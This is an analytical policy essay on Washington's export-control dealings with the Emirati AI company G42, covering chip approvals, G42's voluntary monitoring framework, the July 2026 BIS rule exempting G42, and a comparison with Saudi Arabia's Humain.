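G42 cut its business ties with Chinese firms in November 2023, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, took a seat on its board and gained the right to audit how G42 used its technology. G42 had removed its Huawei equipment by then, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. It obtained export licences for Nvidia chips in 2024.

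Removing Huawei's equipment was a prior action that an inspector could check. The Chinese shareholdings were harder to judge because Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, G42's chairman and the UAE's national security adviser, still controlled them. Some Pentagon officials doubted that G42 would ever separate completely from China, according to Fortune's *US Mulls Letting UAE Buy Over a Million Leading Nvidia Chips* (2025).

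### A campus announced before its terms

In May 2025 the US and UAE governments unveiled a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* said they would protect technology through "a set of joint commitments". In a separate announcement, the department promised "stringent measures to prevent diversion" and better checks on customers. It reserved the campus's computing power for American hyperscalers (the companies that run the largest data centres) and approved cloud companies.

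The investment terms were more exact than the security terms. The White House said the UAE would build or finance American data centres at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. Anyone could check this by comparing the data centres, but nobody could yet check compliance with the security terms because American officials had not written them. *UAE's data center project with U.S. tech firms faces security concerns* (2025) reported that they were still unwritten in June. The New Arab's *US-UAE multi-billion dollar AI data campus deal not finalised* described the project as far from concluded for that reason.

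The UAE did have security measures to offer. Its ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, said that approved Emirati organisations would keep American chips in a "Regulated Technology Environment", a set of physical and cybersecurity rules with regular audits (Al Otaiba, in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*). Semafor reported that G42's data centres already used only Western hardware and kept computing equipment physically separate from the cameras and cooling systems, which an attacker might otherwise use as a way in. It also reported that G42 screened its customers, did not let Chinese nationals work at the sites, and monitored computing levels for signs that a customer was training a very large model.

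Washington then made G42 wait. In October 2025 it approved chip exports to the UAE, but only for American companies such as Oracle, and only after the UAE had agreed to invest an unspecified amount in the United States. G42 executives and Sheikh Tahnoon had travelled to Washington repeatedly that year to ask for chips. Semafor observed that G42's protocols already met industry standards, which left it few security improvements to offer. If a recipient has already done most of what the supplier asks on security, a longer delay is more likely to win concessions on something else, which in this case was investment.

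G42 also developed fallback options by building computing capacity inside the United States, where it needed no export licence, and forming relationships with AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm. Those chipmakers are also American, so they could reduce G42's dependence on Nvidia but not on the US government.

### The approval of November 2025

On 19 November the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, the Saudi state-backed AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. An order that size was worth about $1 billion, according to Business Recorder. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and added that BIS was "engaging with the companies" about them. The department therefore announced its approval while it was still discussing at least some of the details, and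 it could have blocked the exports if the talks had gone badly.

The department did not publish the requirements, which the Middle East Institute called a "vague mandate". Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether G42 met them or whether the department ever relaxed them.

The 35,000 chips approved were a small part of what G42 expected. The draft agreement of May 2025 set aside 100,000 chips a year for the company, from 2025 until at least 2027 and possibly 2030, according to Malay Mail (2025). That makes 300,000 to 600,000 chips in total, so the approval covered between 6 and 12 per cent of G42's share. Before July 2026 G42 had received fewer still, only a "first batch", and Just Security found no published figure for its size.

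In effect, Washington was granting access in stages, with a small first tranche and a large remainder.

### G42's offer to be watched

On 23 February 2026 G42 announced a voluntary "Assurance Compute Framework". In its press release, G42 declared its "intent to develop and implement" the framework, so at that point it was a plan. It has three main parts:

- a "common operating picture", meaning a continuously updated record of where the American chips are, who controls them and what G42 has authorised them to do;
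- cryptographic tracking of the chips' work down to single tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes;
- formal channels through which regulators can raise questions.

Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised the plan before a House committee the next day. He called it a pilot for a voluntary model that would give American policymakers "total transparency" over G42's clusters (Combs (2026), *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). He also said that G42 had agreed to build the common operating picture. The State Department was more cautious a month later, in its account of a meeting with the UAE. It said that the Regulated Technology Environment was "already operational" but that G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the common operating picture (Bloomberg Government (2026), *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export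 Controls Talks After Joint Meeting*).

If it works, the framework would make breaches easier to detect and attribute. Location checks would reveal missing chips, and a log of each customer's use could expose a tenant whose workload did not match its stated business. But a log records the name on the account, so it would reveal a Chinese company behind a shell company only if G42 had checked the ownership properly. G42 would also run the system that monitors it, and Senate Banking Democrats objected that this lets the company define the standards for its own future purchases.

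The framework contains no penalty. A voluntary promise is also easier to drop than a licence condition, because breaking it may not break any law. The State Department came close to setting a penalty in its March statement, which promised continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance", but it did not publish a standard for judging that compliance.

Outside auditors could help, but few firms do this work. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying The Stack* (2026) holds up G42's framework as an example. The consultancy discloses that some of its team helped design G42's Regulated Technology Environment while working for another firm. Their judgement may still be sound, but a government that wants an independent opinion on G42 should ask someone else.

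### The rule of 10 July 2026

In July BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, an export category for close American partners. The Federal Register text still requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to the UAE, except those going to a list of approved recipients.

| Recipient in the UAE | Does an exporter of advanced chips need a licence? | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No | None |
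| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No | 6 April 2027, unless BIS gives notice |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No | None |
| MGX, a state-backed investment company | Yes, but BIS intends to "favorably review" applications | Not applicable |
| All others, including state-owned companies not on the list | Yes | Not applicable |

The exemption applies only if the company that receives the chips and every end user are on the list. A customer who rents the chips over a network may not count as an end user, because BIS did not treat such rentals as exports. So a supplier might treat G42 as the only end user even when someone else was training models on G42's machines.

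If G42 and Core42 have not become US companies by 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, they must apply to keep their status. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule does not define "become US companies". A strict reading would require American majority ownership, while a loose one might accept a new holding company registered in Delaware.

Any other firm in the UAE can use the same application process. The commerce secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The secretary does not have to consult the Defense Department, which normally helps review export licences. BIS will consider the applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record". But it has given no guidance on what applicants should submit to prove them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases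 US Export Controls for UAE*.

The rule also keeps the controls on particular uses and users, such as weapons programmes and blacklisted companies. An exporter that knows its chips are going to one of them still needs a licence, and Morgan Lewis notes that "knowing" includes being aware of a high probability that they are. Requiring a licence for every shipment lets BIS ask questions and set terms before the chips leave, whereas these controls rely on the exporter to notice the problem, and BIS may hear of it only afterwards.

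### What lapsed

Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy criticised the rule in Just Security soon after BIS published it. They argued that G42 could now buy chips without the security conditions the Commerce Department had attached to earlier shipments. The writers also argued that limits on remote use by Chinese customers would lapse, because the department had imposed them through licences that G42's suppliers no longer needed. They saw no new security commitments from the UAE and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia.

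The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave a different account, citing the UAE's military partnership with the United States and its commitment to preventing diversion (*Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE*, 2026). BIS also has an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities. Talal Al Kaissi, chief executive of Core42, said the decision would strengthen AI security and called some of the commentary on it inaccurate (Combs, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, 2026).

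Both accounts can be true. Al Kaissi's company may well keep its guards, logs and customer checks, which it has already paid for and may need for its next application, but the critics are concerned with what Washington can compel. The rule does not mention the Regulated Technology Environment or the assurance framework, so the exemption does not depend on either. If G42 had stopped sending reports that its licence required, BIS could have penalised it for that alone. For chips shipped under the exemption, BIS would have to find a breach of some other rule before it could penalise the company.

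However, G42's access is more limited than the critics suggest when they call it "near-unfettered" and say that it could now buy millions of chips. The exemption lasts nine months, and G42 needs somewhere to put the chips. If 35,000 chips fill a 100-megawatt data centre, the first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus would hold about 70,000. G42 could try to stockpile more, but Nvidia has had more orders than it can fill.

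### G42 and Humain

Humain offers a useful comparison, because the Commerce Department treated it exactly like G42 in November 2025 and quite differently in July 2026.

| | G42 | Humain |
|---|---|---|
| Chips approved in November 2025 | Up to 35,000 | Up to 35,000 |
| Known deliveries before July 2026 | A "first batch" | Some Blackwell chips in December 2025 |
| Security arrangements | A compliance system in operation, plus the voluntary framework | A security plan submitted to US officials |
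| Country's investment pledge to the United States | $1.4 trillion | About $1 trillion |
| Treatment in July 2026 | Exempt until April 2027 | Not included |

A difference in compliance could explain the July decision. G42 had worked on its controls since 2023 and had held American licences since the Biden administration, while Humain was founded only in May 2025. According to MEXC, Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said he had given American officials a "defense package" describing its security, but a plan is weaker evidence of compliance than a working system. The approved list also suggests some care, since it names two Emirati companies and leaves the rest of the country's private sector to apply.

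But compliance does not explain the November decision. G42's controls were just as far ahead of Humain's then, and both companies got the same number of chips on the same day. The announcement coincided with the Saudi crown prince's first visit to the United States since 2018, which is the more obvious reason for including Humain.

By July, neither company had run its new chips long enough to build up much of a record. The biggest change since November was political. The United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran at the end of February, and Iranian missiles and drones had hit data centres in the UAE. According to TNW, the Wall Street Journal reported that Sheikh Tahnoon approached the White House directly after the war began. BIS's announcement of the rule mentioned the UAE's support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, in its first sentence, but did not cite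 an audit of G42.

The two countries differ less in their investment pledges, which are both enormous. But BIS said that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to match its own data centres with investment in American ones, and the department had already used chip approvals to press for that money.

The Emirati leadership also has reported financial ties to the president's family. Senate Banking Democrats say a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency firm, for about $500 million four days before the inauguration in January 2025. Trump family entities reportedly received at least $187 million up front. MGX later used the firm's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. When BIS promised MGX favourable treatment in a rule, Senator Elizabeth Warren called on the commerce secretary, Howard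 Lutnick, to testify about it, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

Helberg rejected the suggestion that the investment had bought chips. He told Congress that the UAE could have received the technology without the investment, because the United States wants to export AI chips. TNW notes that no one has found improper conduct by any party.

The timing gives the suspicion only limited support. G42 waited ten months after the World Liberty purchase for its first approval under Trump, and Washington left it out of the October round. The UAE was also not the only country with a financial tie to the family. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund had put $2 billion into the investment firm of Jared Kushner, the president's son-in-law. The war fits the July date much better. But the promise to MGX is hard to explain as a reward for compliance, because BIS singled out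 one company for favorable treatment of its future applications and gave no reason related to its security record.

Politics therefore seems to explain more of the difference between G42 and Humain than compliance does, although G42's controls probably made the decision easier to defend. Confidential inspections could change that judgement. Saudi Arabia has also had outside checks. The Commerce Department approved Alvarez & Marsal as the security consultant for the AI chips in a supercomputer at KAUST, a Saudi university.

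The pattern resembles the IMF's softer terms for countries with powerful allies. Other governments may conclude from the UAE's case that political support counts for more than audits, which would give them less reason to spend money on audits. Just Security expects Israel, Saudi Arabia and the rest of the Gulf to ask for similar treatment, and Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to be the template if they get it.

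### How firm Washington was

In the bargaining model, *q* is the chance that the supplier would refuse access without its condition. The United States held out for six months, giving G42 nothing under the May 2025 agreement despite a presidential announcement and repeated visits from the company's chairman. Rachel Ziemba, a risk analyst quoted by Semafor, thought overstretched officials might explain some of the delay. Even so, the fear that Washington could no longer refuse access once the deal was public turned out to be exaggerated.

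Which conditions Washington held out for is a separate question. The model uses a single *q*, but a supplier can be firm about one condition and soft about another. Suppose access is worth 60 more to the recipient than its fallback. If the supplier has an 80 per cent chance of refusing a sale over investment, the recipient will give up as much as 48 to meet an investment demand. If the chance of refusal over an audit is only 20 per cent, it will give up no more than 12 to meet an audit demand. It would then accept an investment demand that required it to give up 40, but reject an audit that required it to give up 20.

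The public record fits this pattern better from 2025 on than before. In 2023 and 2024, American pressure led G42 to remove Huawei's equipment, a costly and visible security step. In 2025 and 2026, the concessions officials described most precisely were financial.

The case provides less evidence about *p*, the chance that the supplier would cut off a recipient after a breach. No government has publicly accused G42 of breaking the terms of its new licences, so Washington has had no public occasion to carry out the threat. The July rule reduced what Washington could easily withhold. Before the rule, an official with doubts about G42 could delay the next shipment by not signing a licence. For the nine months afterwards, stopping the chips would take a new rule or evidence of a forbidden use. Washington gave up the option of delay before G42 had received more than a first batch, so it had not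 seen how G42 would handle a larger one.

Much of that leverage returns in April 2027, when the exemptions for G42 and Core42 expire. If G42 has filled only the first 200 megawatts by then, withholding chips would hurt it, because it will still need them for 80 per cent of the one-gigawatt cluster it is building, and the whole campus is five times the size of that cluster. The threat is weaker against the state behind G42. Emirati government agencies and the eight American companies keep their exemptions, so the UAE would go on receiving chips even if G42 did not.

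### The sale of G42

G42 appears to take the deadline seriously. According to TNW, Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was to set up a new company in the United States. G42 had made no final decision and declined to comment. A national champion would be unlikely to discuss giving up control if it thought renewal was certain, although talks require little commitment and may be a way to impress Washington.

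American ownership could do more for security than a long list of conditions. American courts and agencies can reach an American parent company directly, and its owners would have the right to decide anything the conditions don't cover, such as whether to accept a doubtful new customer.

How much of this the United States gets depends on the undefined phrase in the rule. Even if an American shareholder held 51 per cent of the votes, the data centres, the staff and most of the customers could remain in Emirati hands. If the new vehicle were American only on paper, the same people would make the same decisions as before.

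A sale would also be a single event, like accession to the EU. TNW calls ownership "the only structure that does not need renewing", which is why it appeals to a company planning a multi-gigawatt campus. The drawback for the United States is that G42 would no longer have to show every year or so that it had behaved well. BIS could avoid this by giving the new company a permission that also expired, or by writing the assurance framework into the terms of the sale, but it has not said it will do either.

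### Events since July

On the day BIS published the rule, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the administration no longer intended to replace the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morgan Lewis. The Gulf governments could therefore expect more country-by-country decisions.

The war has also slowed the Gulf's building plans. Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again in July, after a ceasefire collapsed. Just Security estimated that a six-month delay, higher construction costs and war insurance would together push the returns on a new data centre in the UAE below those in the United States. Slower building gives Washington more time to use its leverage, because G42 will have installed fewer chips by April. But it also makes the chips worth less to G42, which somewhat weakens the threat to withhold them.

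In October G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said AI services could become an export business for the UAE, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. The company expected the first 200 megawatts of the campus to start operating in 2026. Selling AI services abroad means serving more remote customers from more countries, and the July rule removed the licences Washington had used to set limits on such customers.

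The November 2026 rule on remote access restored one of those limits. It applies to G42's data centres too, because it is a control on end use and the July exemption does not override such controls. Without a licence, a data centre can provide Chinese companies with at most the computing power of about 220 B300 chips, less than 1 per cent of what Washington approved for G42 a year earlier.

The rule does not restore the other conditions. G42 does not have to report where its chips are, follow a set standard for protecting model weights, or admit auditors. The rule also still allows Chinese customers below the threshold. Washington imposed the new limit as a late condition on data centres everywhere, when it could have kept the old limit as a condition of G42's exemption.

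The rule's deadline for data centres that already had large Chinese customers is 17 February 2027, seven weeks before G42's exemption expires. If G42 has any such customers, BIS should know about them before it decides on renewal. By then Democrats will control both houses of Congress and can call the officials responsible to testify. If BIS refused to renew the exemption, or made renewal depend on published security terms, that would be the first clear sign since 2024 that the US government will use its leverage over G42 for security.
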